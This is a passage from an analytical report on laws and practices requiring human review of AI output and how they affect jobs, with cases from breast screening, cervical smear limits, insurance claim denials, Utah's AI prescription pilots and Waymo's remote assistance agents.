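Most of the difference is between broad groups of occupations, such as office support and management. When Gan compared occupations within the same group, the effect over 2019–2025 shrank by about four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. Rising demand for healthcare, education and management, rather than AI, could explain much of the pattern.

Gan then compared the same occupations across industries. In 2022–2025, production-heavy occupations grew more slowly in industries where more firms had used AI in 2017. But the estimate for 2016–2019 was similar in size, though not statistically significant, and the 2022–2025 effect disappeared once Gan accounted for the use of specialised software.

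The results most consistent with an AI effect are for occupations that involve a lot of producing and use AI heavily. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of 4.6 per cent between 2022 and 2025, while it grew in each of the three groups that were low on one or both measures. But Gan could not show that the combination reduced employment more than the two characteristics would separately. The data on AI use also come from the end of that period, so changes in employment may have influenced how much people used AI.

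Between 2019 and 2025, employment grew more slowly in production-heavy occupations than in others, but average pay rose faster, which makes it harder to attribute the slower job growth simply to falling demand. The lowest-paid workers may have left first, which would raise the average without raising anyone's pay.

None of these figures measures r. Total employment depends on both the labour needed per unit and the number of units produced, so an occupation could keep its size because people still did most of the checking or because output grew. Separating the two would require records of how much work firms produce and how long their staff spend checking it.

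## What laws on human review require

Some laws require an operator to keep a person in the process even where review costs more than it saves. Such a mandate sets a minimum for r, the share of checking that people still do, but how high that minimum is depends on the wording. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, Khan (2026) surveyed American state and federal bills and found that they variously call for "oversight", "meaningful review", "involvement" or "intervention". Khan sorts the bills into four types, and the table gives an enacted law for each.

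| Type of mandate | Enacted example | Human work it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Simple review | Virginia, 2025: critical criminal-justice decisions need human involvement | Possibly a few seconds |
| Authority to override | California's AB 1979, 2026: health facilities must take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment | None directly |
| Independent evaluation | California's SB 947, 2026: a person must corroborate a dismissal that rests mainly on software | Time to examine some evidence |
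| Reserved tasks | Texas, 2025: no use of algorithms to deny health benefits | The whole decision |

Some laws of the first type let the operator avoid review. AB 3030 (California Legislature, 2024) requires a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to tell them so, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. A printed disclaimer costs almost nothing, so the clinic has reason to pay for review only if the disclaimer would put patients off. Khan warns that under this kind of rule even a cursory review can become an "escape clause".

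A right to override protects the judgment of existing staff but doesn't give them time to use it. A nurse with ten seconds for each alert may be free to reject it but unable to tell whether she should. Unions and professional associations have often supported bills of this type. Khan's examples include a federal bill for health workers and the original version of a New York bill, which would have let media workers approve, deny or modify any AI-generated content in the newsroom.

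Laws that reserve tasks for people secure the most work, because a person has to do the task rather than check it. A 2026 Rhode Island law allows AI to support mental healthcare but not to replace its therapeutic functions. An Illinois bill lists nursing tasks that AI could not perform, including triage and care plans. More broadly, AB 1979 would bar health facilities from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional, according to CalMatters. But even reserved work may take fewer hours if AI gathers the records and drafts the notes.

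California also reserved whole jobs for people in 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists a law that prohibits the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI, and another that requires public school employees and contractors to be people. A third requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. The amount of work this third law protects depends on how many customers ask for a person, so a company with a better chatbot would need fewer staff.

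### What became of California's bills

By 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed seven of nine AI bills that unions had pushed for and vetoed the other two, which would have protected health workers (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Some of the bills had been weakened before they reached him.

California's SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. An earlier version of the bill required this person to conduct an independent investigation, but the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output.

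Suppose warehouse software recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner recorded 40 idle minutes a day. A manager could corroborate this by opening the scanner log. If the scanner was faulty, the log would contain the same mistake, and the manager would need to talk to the worker or her supervisor to find out. The law allows that conversation but doesn't require it. If the manager concludes that the software's output is wrong or misleading, the employer is not allowed to use it.

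The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review cost $150 of a manager's time, an employer that considered only this penalty would skip it unless the chance of being caught exceeded 30 per cent. The real threshold is probably lower, because public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, and once they show that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove it complied. Earlier versions of the bill, set out in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would also have let workers sue for damages themselves.

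Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which Khan describes as protecting health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have done much less. It would have stopped a hospital or developer from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI was a superseding cause, meaning a later act or omission that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. The hospital or developer could still have argued that the clinician deserved most of the blame, and patients could still have sued the clinician for malpractice.

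The bill would also have stopped employers from punishing clinicians solely for overriding or relying on the AI. Employers could not have used a policy of always deferring to the system as a defence.

California bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Because AB 2575 was vetoed, they can still argue that a person should have prevented the harm. This gives developers another reason to want a clinician to review their software's output before it affects a patient.

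SB 1011, which would have covered gas and electricity companies, came closest to describing what a reviewer needs. An earlier version required reviewers to have relevant expertise, enough time and information, and authority to reject the AI's output without being penalised. It also ruled out performance targets that made rejection impractical, and required enough staff that review was not "rendered nominal by understaffing". GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) shows that amendments in May 2026 removed these criteria, left a general duty to maintain staffing for "meaningful" review, and let the utilities regulator decide what was sufficient. Ten days later the bill's author had it moved to the inactive file. It was still there in July, and the two-year session has since ended.

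### Protection, reassurance or protected jobs

Unions defend these laws as protection for both the public and their members. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions, called the September signings a way to "win against AI taking over our jobs and workplaces". National Nurses United argued that AB 2575 would keep AI companies and hospitals from scapegoating the health worker who used the tool. In Khan's view, reserving a task for people protects both their jobs and their right to do the most essential parts of their work.

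Hospitals object that the laws address a problem they don't have. In the letter *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (California Hospital Association, 2026), a coalition opposing the bill told senators that providers use AI to assist with care, not to make decisions about it. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, Farouk (2026) made a similar argument against that bill on the association's behalf, and stressed that AI helps clinicians detect illness earlier. But if hospitals do leave every decision to clinicians, a law that requires them to do so should be little burden to them.

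Other critics think the mandates may make the public feel protected when nobody has the time or authority to change anything. Khan cites researchers who have called the human in the loop "procedural theater" and a "comforting distraction". The remedy would be a stronger mandate, or direct tests of whether the system is safe.

Some mandates arguably protect jobs at the public's expense. As the unions describe them, neither the university law nor the schools law depends on whether AI does the work worse than a person. In Chanda's experiment, physicians who reviewed a more accurate AI introduced more errors than they corrected, so a law requiring their review on grounds of accuracy would have reduced accuracy there. Voters may still want human teachers for other reasons, but the mandate would then need a justification other than residual liability.

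### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and credit. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Under Article 14, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 26, the operator must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

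Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output, so one employee who monitors a system and can stop it may be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They worry that developers will try to meet the requirement with a warning in the manual. Awareness may not help much, since training about automation bias did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiments.

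The duty also falls on the developer, who has less control over the problem than the operator. A developer can change the display and the instructions, but the operator decides how many cases a reviewer handles in a day, which affects how tired she gets. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read as giving operators a matching duty for the causes they control.

Either duty would be hard for a regulator to enforce. One missed error doesn't prove automation bias, because an attentive person could have missed it too. Evidence of a pattern would have to come from many decisions, and rerunning them as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records, including time stamps that suggest inattention.

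It may also be unclear what the reviewer should have decided. In one example, a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the developer's fairness threshold of 80 per cent. With so few candidates, the employer's reviewer might reasonably still consider the process fair. EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the developer's threshold.

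A developer worried about fines could make reviewers too distrustful by designing a system that constantly warns that its results may be wrong. The operator would then have to deal with the extra false alarms.

Some systems avoid these rules because a human is supposed to be involved. Article 6 exempts certain systems that pose no significant risk, including some that look for departures from earlier decisions and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The developer decides whether its own system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias could give such a system more influence than its developer intended, yet the duty to address that bias applies only to systems classed as high-risk.

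The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### When a human decision still counts as automated

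An older rule already applies under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, so an operator that relies on either needs reviewers only for people who object.

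Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives operators an obvious reason to add a token human. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited that tactic in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank formally decided whether to lend, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a firm could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

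Dutch courts have disagreed about how much a human reviewer has to do. Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for fraud. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted Uber's claim that employees in its risk team had reviewed the cases. The appeal court ruled against Uber in 2023, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decision. For its review to count under this ruling, an operator has to pay for reviewers who know the subject and do some investigating of their own.

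### Claims denied in about a second

The best-documented case of review in name only comes from health insurance. Many American states require insurers to involve a doctor before refusing a claim on medical grounds. In 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off such refusals in batches. A fairly simple program, PXDX, compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and doctors then rejected the claims that didn't match. According to internal records, they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

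At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, less than a third of one full-time job over the two months. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, meeting the same requirement would have taken more than 70 of them working full time.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that PXDX sped up payment and that nobody went without care because of the reviews, which took place after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill, and some sued. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case proceed, without deciding whether the patients were right. That part includes a claim that Cigna broke the terms of its own health plans, which required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary.

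Washington's 2026 law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health benefit. Whether the law prevents a repeat of the Cigna case depends on what counts as a review. Texas avoids that question by keeping algorithms out of denials, but an insurer there could still give a doctor too little time to read the file. Regulators could check for that by requiring insurers to report how long their doctors spend on each denial and how often they disagree with the software.

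### Utah's shrinking requirement

Utah has designed a review requirement that decreases in stages. Its AI office can suspend state rules for a company that agrees to a supervised trial. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

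The pilot therefore moves from approving prescriptions in advance to reviewing a sample of them. If Nolla treated 10,000 people, a physician would have approved prescriptions in advance for 1 per cent of them.

The early reviews also provide a little evidence about the error rate. Suppose each patient gets one prescription and the physician finds nothing wrong with the first 100. If she would have noticed every error, Utah could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 3 per cent. If she still had found nothing wrong after 500, the limit would be about 0.6 per cent. If she noticed only 60 per cent of errors, as in the earlier invented example, the limits would be about 5 and 1 per cent. That may be good enough for a mild acne cream, but it would be poor evidence for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand.

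An earlier Utah pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. When it began in January 2026, news reports said physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could work alone. Counting by class is safer than counting patients, because an AI that handles blood-pressure tablets well might still make mistakes with antidepressants. It also gives physicians new work whenever the company adds a class.

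Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI, so a patient could claim for a bad renewal even if no physician had approved it. The company also told the state that its AI's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. That test came before the pilot and involved a different task, so it doesn't show how often the renewals are wrong.

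## Labour in jobs where a human check is required

Most laws on human review of AI are too new for anyone to measure their effect on employment, but breast screening, cervical screening and driverless taxis have longer histories. In each, a rule or standard practice set the amount of human checking, and operators later automated part of the work.

### One reader instead of two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because the second sometimes finds a cancer that the first missed. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Their Swedish trial, MASAI, tested whether AI could replace most of the second readings.

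Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading. In the first group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to read the image before turning the marks on. (Mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had first read a scan without AI.)

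Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the group screened without AI. Including the meetings at which two radiologists settle difficult cases, there were 1.15 readings per woman with AI and 2.07 without. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, with almost the same number of false positives (772 and 765).

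Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would have done harm, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, or roughly 82 and 93 women.

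MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers chose a margin of 20 per cent in advance, after weighing extra interval cancers against the reading that AI would save. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because the upper end of that interval is below 1.20, but it would have failed with a margin of 15 per cent. The interval also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The results are compatible with an increase of 18 per cent, or about 17 more cases in a group of this size.

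The trial compared two radiologists working without AI to what was usually one radiologist working with it. It had no group in which one radiologist worked without AI or the AI worked alone, so its results don't show exactly how much the remaining radiologist contributed.

### What the remaining reader found

The table shows the AI group's results from an earlier analysis by Lång and colleagues, which covered the first 80,000 women. It leaves out 306 examinations that the software failed to score.

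| AI risk score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

At 50 examinations an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist spends about 100 hours reading low-scoring examinations for each cancer she finds in them. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*), or about $285 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. At that rate, finding each of these cancers would cost about $29,000 in reading time. Leaving aside false alarms, the reading is worth paying for if finding the cancer late would do more than $29,000 of harm.

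If the programme had instead let the software clear every examination that scored 1 to 7, readings in this group would have fallen from 46,345 to fewer than 16,000. The programme would have missed up to six of the 244 cancers, although some of those women may have reported a lump and been tested anyway. Having a person read every image therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the reading that remained after AI took over most second readings. Lång and colleagues say that leaving the final decision to radiologists was a practical way to meet medical and legal requirements. Software like Vara's, which can report normal screens without direct review, could remove much of this work.

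Radiologists contributed more at the high-risk end of the scale. Over the whole trial the software flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9 per cent. Recalling all 655 would have brought back about 400 more women for tests and raised the total number of recalls by 36 per cent. Some of those 400 may have had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed, but the whole group screened with the software had no more interval cancers than the trial allowed.

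### Why less reading did not mean fewer radiologists

The MASAI trial measured the number of readings but not the effect on jobs, and the same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Lång and colleagues estimate that AI saved the equivalent of 4.6 months of one radiologist's reading over the first 80,000 women. The researchers did not time the readings, so this estimate assumes that a reading takes as long with AI as without it.

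Reading screening mammograms also takes up only a small part of most radiologists' year. Eleven of the 16 read more than 5,000 examinations a year. At 50 an hour, 5,000 examinations take 100 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. A 44 per cent cut would free 44 of those hours, which a hospital could easily fill with other work. AJMC (2026) quotes a news release in which the final results' lead author, Jessie Gommers, said that radiologists could use the time for other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. Because a radiologist read every examination, the study could not have supported replacing health professionals with AI, and ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* quotes Gommers as saying that it does not.

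The saving also depends on the rules of the screening programme. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Germany's programme requires two independent radiologists to interpret each mammogram, even though screening programmes are short of radiologists. If Germany used the same software but kept this rule, it would still need two readings per woman, however accurate the software became. AI could save labour there only by making each reading quicker.

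### Demand for radiologists

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said about a decade ago that radiologists were obsolete. American radiologists' pay has risen since then, and demand for them is growing. The American College of Radiology's *An Ongoing Partnership* cites a federal projection that the supply of radiologists will meet only 90 per cent of demand in 2038.

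In Britain, the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by an average of 5.9 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025, while the number of consultant radiologists grew by 3.9 per cent a year, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Over five years that compounds to 33 per cent more scans and 21 per cent more consultants, or about 10 per cent more scans per consultant. The growth in scans may be overstated, because the comparison starts in the first year of the pandemic.

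Three-quarters of British radiology departments use AI, but it has made little difference to their workload. Among those that use it to help interpret images, 13 per cent said it had reduced their workload, 15 per cent said it had increased it, and nearly all the rest saw no change. One radiologist told the college that AI slowed the reporting of stroke scans, because the radiologist had to check its output, often found it wrong and had to explain why in the report.

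Even a much better AI would leave radiologists with plenty of work. Reporting scans takes 48 per cent of a consultant's time, and the rest goes on work such as meetings about patients, advice to other doctors and teaching. An AI that halved the time needed to report each scan would save 24 per cent of a consultant's hours. If the number of scans kept growing at 5.9 per cent a year, it would double in about 12 years, and reporting would again take as many hours as it does now.

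The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that Britain is short of 2,313 full-time consultants, or 32 per cent of what it needs. A professional body's estimate of need can be much higher than hospitals' demand for labour. In 2025, 38 per cent of departments had a recruitment freeze, twice the share a year earlier. But hospitals also spent £362 million, enough to pay more than 3,000 consultants, on outsourced reporting, extra work by their own staff and temporary doctors. They were willing to buy more hours from radiologists, even while many of them refused to create permanent posts.

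This evidence does not show that a required human check saved radiologists' jobs. Their pay and numbers could have risen because patients had more scans, because training and licensing limit the supply of radiologists, or because the AI was not good enough to save them much time. The requirement will matter more once AI can report many scans as accurately as a radiologist, since hospitals could then use fewer radiologists if the rules allowed it.

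### A legal limit on smears per day

American law requires a person to look at each cervical smear slide and limits how many one person may look at in a day. Birdsong (2012) traces the limit to a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* article about women whose smears laboratories had wrongly reported as normal. Staff at some of those laboratories read about 200 slides a day or more. Congress passed a law in 1988, and the regulations that followed set a maximum of 100 slides per person in 24 hours. Birdsong acknowledges that no robust data supported that figure, though some limit was clearly necessary.

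The work changed in 2003, when the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System. It scans each slide and picks out 22 small areas for a cytotechnologist, the laboratory worker who screens smears, to examine. If she finds nothing abnormal in those areas, she can report the smear as negative. Otherwise she has to examine the whole slide. The maximum for this system is 200 slides a day, twice the limit for reading by hand (Gagnon, 2012). A rival system that arrived five years later had a limit of 170, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*.

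The regulators then changed how laboratories had to count. Under the FDA method, a slide counts as 1 if a person examines all of it by hand, as 0.5 if she looks only at the selected areas, and as 1.5 if she does both. The total can't exceed 100. If m is the share of slides that need a full examination after the first look, the average slide counts as

0.5(1 − m) + 1.5m = 0.5 + m

and the most that one person can screen in a day is 100/(0.5 + m).

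| Slides that need a full examination | Most slides per person per day |
|---|---|
| 0% | 200 |
| 10% | 167 |
| 20% | 143 |
| 30% | 125 |
| 50% | 100 |

If more than half the slides need a full examination, the imager reduces the number that a cytotechnologist may screen. A better imager can raise the number by sending her fewer slides to examine in full, but never to more than double what she could screen without an imager. The FDA (2016) equates half a slide with 2.4 minutes of an eight-hour day. Even if she could reliably check the selected areas in one minute, she would have to stop at 200 slides. The rule therefore sets a minimum amount of labour for each smear, which a laboratory can't avoid by buying better technology. It also makes nominal review harder than it is under a rule that requires only a signature. Cigna's doctors reportedly met a rule of that kind in 1.2 seconds. However,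 the limit on slides can't ensure that a cytotechnologist pays attention for the full 2.4 minutes.

Elsheikh (2012) estimated that American laboratories processed over 55 million smears, 50 to 65 per cent of them with an imager. If the share was 60 per cent and a fifth of those slides needed a full examination, screening the smears would take about 1,800 people working at the legal limit for 250 days a year. Reading every slide by hand would take 2,200, so the imagers would have cut the minimum workforce by 18 per cent. The real workforce would have been larger, because the regulations forbid laboratories to treat the limit as a target.

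Elsheikh reports that many studies found the imagers more sensitive than reading by hand. It is harder to tell whether the limit itself prevented errors, because it applied to laboratories across the country at the same time.

The limit also does not maintain the number of smears. In 2012 national guidelines recommended that most women have a smear only every three years. For a woman who had been having one every year, following that advice would cut the work on her slides by two-thirds, with no change in the limit or the technology.

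### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Companies first tested driverless taxis with a safety driver in every car, then removed the drivers as the software improved. Utah's prescription pilot similarly stops requiring advance approval after the first 100 patients. People still help the taxis, but they do it remotely.

In February 2026 about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for Waymo's 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer requests from the cars instead of watching them continuously. A car's software sends a request when it is uncertain how to proceed, and it can accept or reject the answer. As with the selective review of medical records, an error that the software doesn't detect may go unnoticed.

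Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars were providing more than 400,000 rides a week, so each ride used an average of less than two minutes of an agent's time. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, an assumed figure, human drivers would have needed about 200,000 hours to cover the same 4 million miles, about 17 times as many hours as the agents worked.

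The comparison leaves out the other people who keep the cars running. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviews a depot worker about jobs such as cleaning the back seats, which a taxi driver might otherwise do. The number of cars per agent may also have changed. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. If 70 agents were still on duty, each would have covered about 60 cars, but Waymo may have hired more agents.

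An average ratio also does not show when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's cars sent requests for an agent to confirm that it was safe to cross junctions where the traffic lights had failed. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo said that a car waits until an agent answers, and that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area at some point over 11 hours. If all 829 had sent requests at the same moment, 70 agents would have had about 12 cars each. An operator can employ extra agents for such events, improve the software so that it sends fewer requests, or accept that cars will sometimes block the road.

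Outsiders can't calculate how many errors the remote agents prevent. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their agents intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Agents can also cause errors. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject agents' suggestions, but this one did not. No federal standards govern the agents' work.

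Insurance prices give indirect evidence about the cost of errors. Pony AI, a Chinese company with 2,768 driverless taxis in September 2026, says in its quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), that insuring one of its newest vehicles costs about 40 per cent as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50 per cent in 2025. Premiums also depend on where the cars drive and how much the insurer wants the business, so they are not a direct measure of safety. But the lower premiums suggest that an insurer can cover the residual liability from driving at a lower price when nobody is at the wheel.

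Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three self-driving vehicles, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but they have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. Under the old ratio, Pony AI's present fleet would need about 920 operators on duty, compared with about 65 at Waymo's ratio. If Pony AI's cars need help as rarely as Waymo's do, more than nine in ten of those 920 jobs would exist only because of the rule.

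The remaining jobs don't necessarily go to people in the cities where the cars drive. Half of Waymo's remote assistance workforce is overseas, and the company told a Senate hearing that it has agents in the Philippines. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a union for Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta blames Waymo for lower pay. This is the union's claim, not a measured effect, and pay could also have fallen for other reasons, such as more people driving.

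Demand for the service is growing fast. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a record for the state, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But if each mile needs only one-seventeenth as much human time as before, the cars would have to cover 17 times as many miles as human drivers did to keep total hours of human work the same. More depot work would lower that figure, but the growth required would probably still be implausible in a city that already has plenty of taxis.

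### Separating the requirement from growth, shortages and technology

Technology reduces the human time each unit of work takes, but a required human check sets a minimum. An employer that is already short of staff can save a lot of labour before it has anyone to spare.

Breast screening can show how these causes combine. Suppose a clinic with double reading needs 100 hours of radiologists' time a week but has 68, matching the 32 per cent shortage that the Royal College of Radiologists reports for British radiology as a whole. Suppose also that the number of mammograms grows by 5.9 per cent a year, the British rate for complex scans. The table applies the workload from the first 80,000 women in MASAI to this invented clinic, assuming that every reading takes the same time.

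| Rule | Hours needed now | Hours needed in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read every examination | 100 | 133 |
| One person reads scores 1–9, two read score 10 | 56 | 74 |
| Software clears scores 1–7 alone | 19 | 25 |

Under the second rule, the clinic would go from a shortage of 32 hours to a surplus of 12, but growth would turn that into a shortage of 6 within five years, so the clinic would have little reason to dismiss anyone. Under the third rule, it would need less than 40 per cent of its present reading hours even after five years of growth. The software is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the requirement that a person read every examination.

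A researcher who looked only at the number of radiologists could easily miss this effect. If the clinic adopted the second rule and kept all its staff, the legal requirement for a human reader might seem to have saved their jobs, when the shortage and the growth in mammograms would have been enough to keep them employed. The reverse mistake is possible with cervical smears. Employment could fall because women had fewer tests, even though the limit still protected the labour spent on each slide.

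To isolate the effect of a requirement, researchers need places that use the same technology under different rules. Cervical screening may allow such a comparison. New York State's Wadsworth Center (2026) has proposed limiting each person to 80 cervical slides a day. The federal limit is 100, so a laboratory whose staff worked at the New York limit would need 25 per cent more people to read the same number of slides by hand. Researchers could compare staffing, pay and missed cancers in New York with those in states that apply only the federal limit, after allowing for differences in the number of women tested.

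## Whether enough competent reviewers will be trained

A law that requires a competent person to check an AI's work can't ensure that one is available. Reviewers usually become competent by doing the work first. In the experiment on AI-written code, advanced programmers caught a far larger share of the hidden defects than beginners. An accountant who has prepared several hundred tax returns has made many of the usual mistakes and knows where to look for them. If AI prepares the returns, her firm can save money by hiring fewer trainees, but it may have nobody to replace her in 15 years.

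### How fewer juniors become fewer reviewers

Gan describes this process with two equations. The first is for skill gained through practice:

v(t + 1) = (1 − a) × v(t) + Φ(λ × e × s)

Here v(t) is a worker's skill at judging work in year t, and a is the share of that skill that fades each year. The product e × s, from Gan's labour-demand formula, is how much of the producing people still do, so it measures practice. λ is a scaling factor, and Φ converts practice into new skill. As AI takes over more of the producing, s falls and people gain less skill. If an expert stopped practising and 5 per cent of her skill faded each year (an invented figure), she would lose half of it in about 14 years.

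The second equation is for the number of senior staff, S:

S(t + 1) = (1 − b) × S(t) + μ × N(t − L)

Each year a share b of the seniors leave. Their replacements come from the N novices of L years earlier, a share μ of whom become senior. If firms start hiring fewer novices, the number of seniors, S, stays the same for L years, because everyone who becomes senior in that time started before the change.

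Gan illustrates the timing by setting b, the share of seniors who leave each year, at 3.3 per cent, which implies an average senior career of about 30 years. Once the training lag ends, the gap between the current and eventual numbers of seniors halves about every 21 years. An invented profession might have 10,000 seniors and take in 660 novices a year, half of whom become senior after ten years. If the number of novices falls permanently by a fifth, the profession will still have 10,000 seniors ten years later. It will have about 9,400 after 20 years, 9,000 after 31 and eventually 8,000. An employer who noticed the shortage only when it began would have to wait another ten years for new trainees to qualify.

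Even with fewer novices, the same profession could keep all 10,000 seniors if 62.5 per cent of the novices became senior instead of 50 per cent. Firms that now lose or turn away many of their juniors might manage that.

The number of seniors can fall in any model where seniors start as juniors. Gan makes the more specific claim that each senior would also be a worse judge, for lack of practice. If there were 20 per cent fewer seniors and each had 10 per cent less skill, their total capacity would be 28 per cent lower. Gan can't test this claim yet, because the data end in 2025 and the affected juniors have not become seniors.

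Catalini and colleagues call the loss of trainees the "Missing Junior Loop". They also claim that the remaining experts face a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior professionals turn what they know into data that trains AI to replace them. For example, every correction a radiologist makes to an AI draft could become a training example for the next version. An individual expert may still gain by supplying the data, since she earns a fee and others would probably supply it if she refused.

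Fewer juniors would mean fewer reviewers, but if AI learned the experts' judgment, employers would need fewer reviewers too, so the two claims together do not establish that there will be a shortage. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, more than twice the eventual fall in the number of seniors in the invented profession. AI also improves much faster than people can train. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, the best AI score on a test of doctoral-level science rose from 39 per cent in late 2023 to about 94 per cent in 2026. A shortage is most likely in work where AI learns to produce convincing results but people still have to judge them.

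### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

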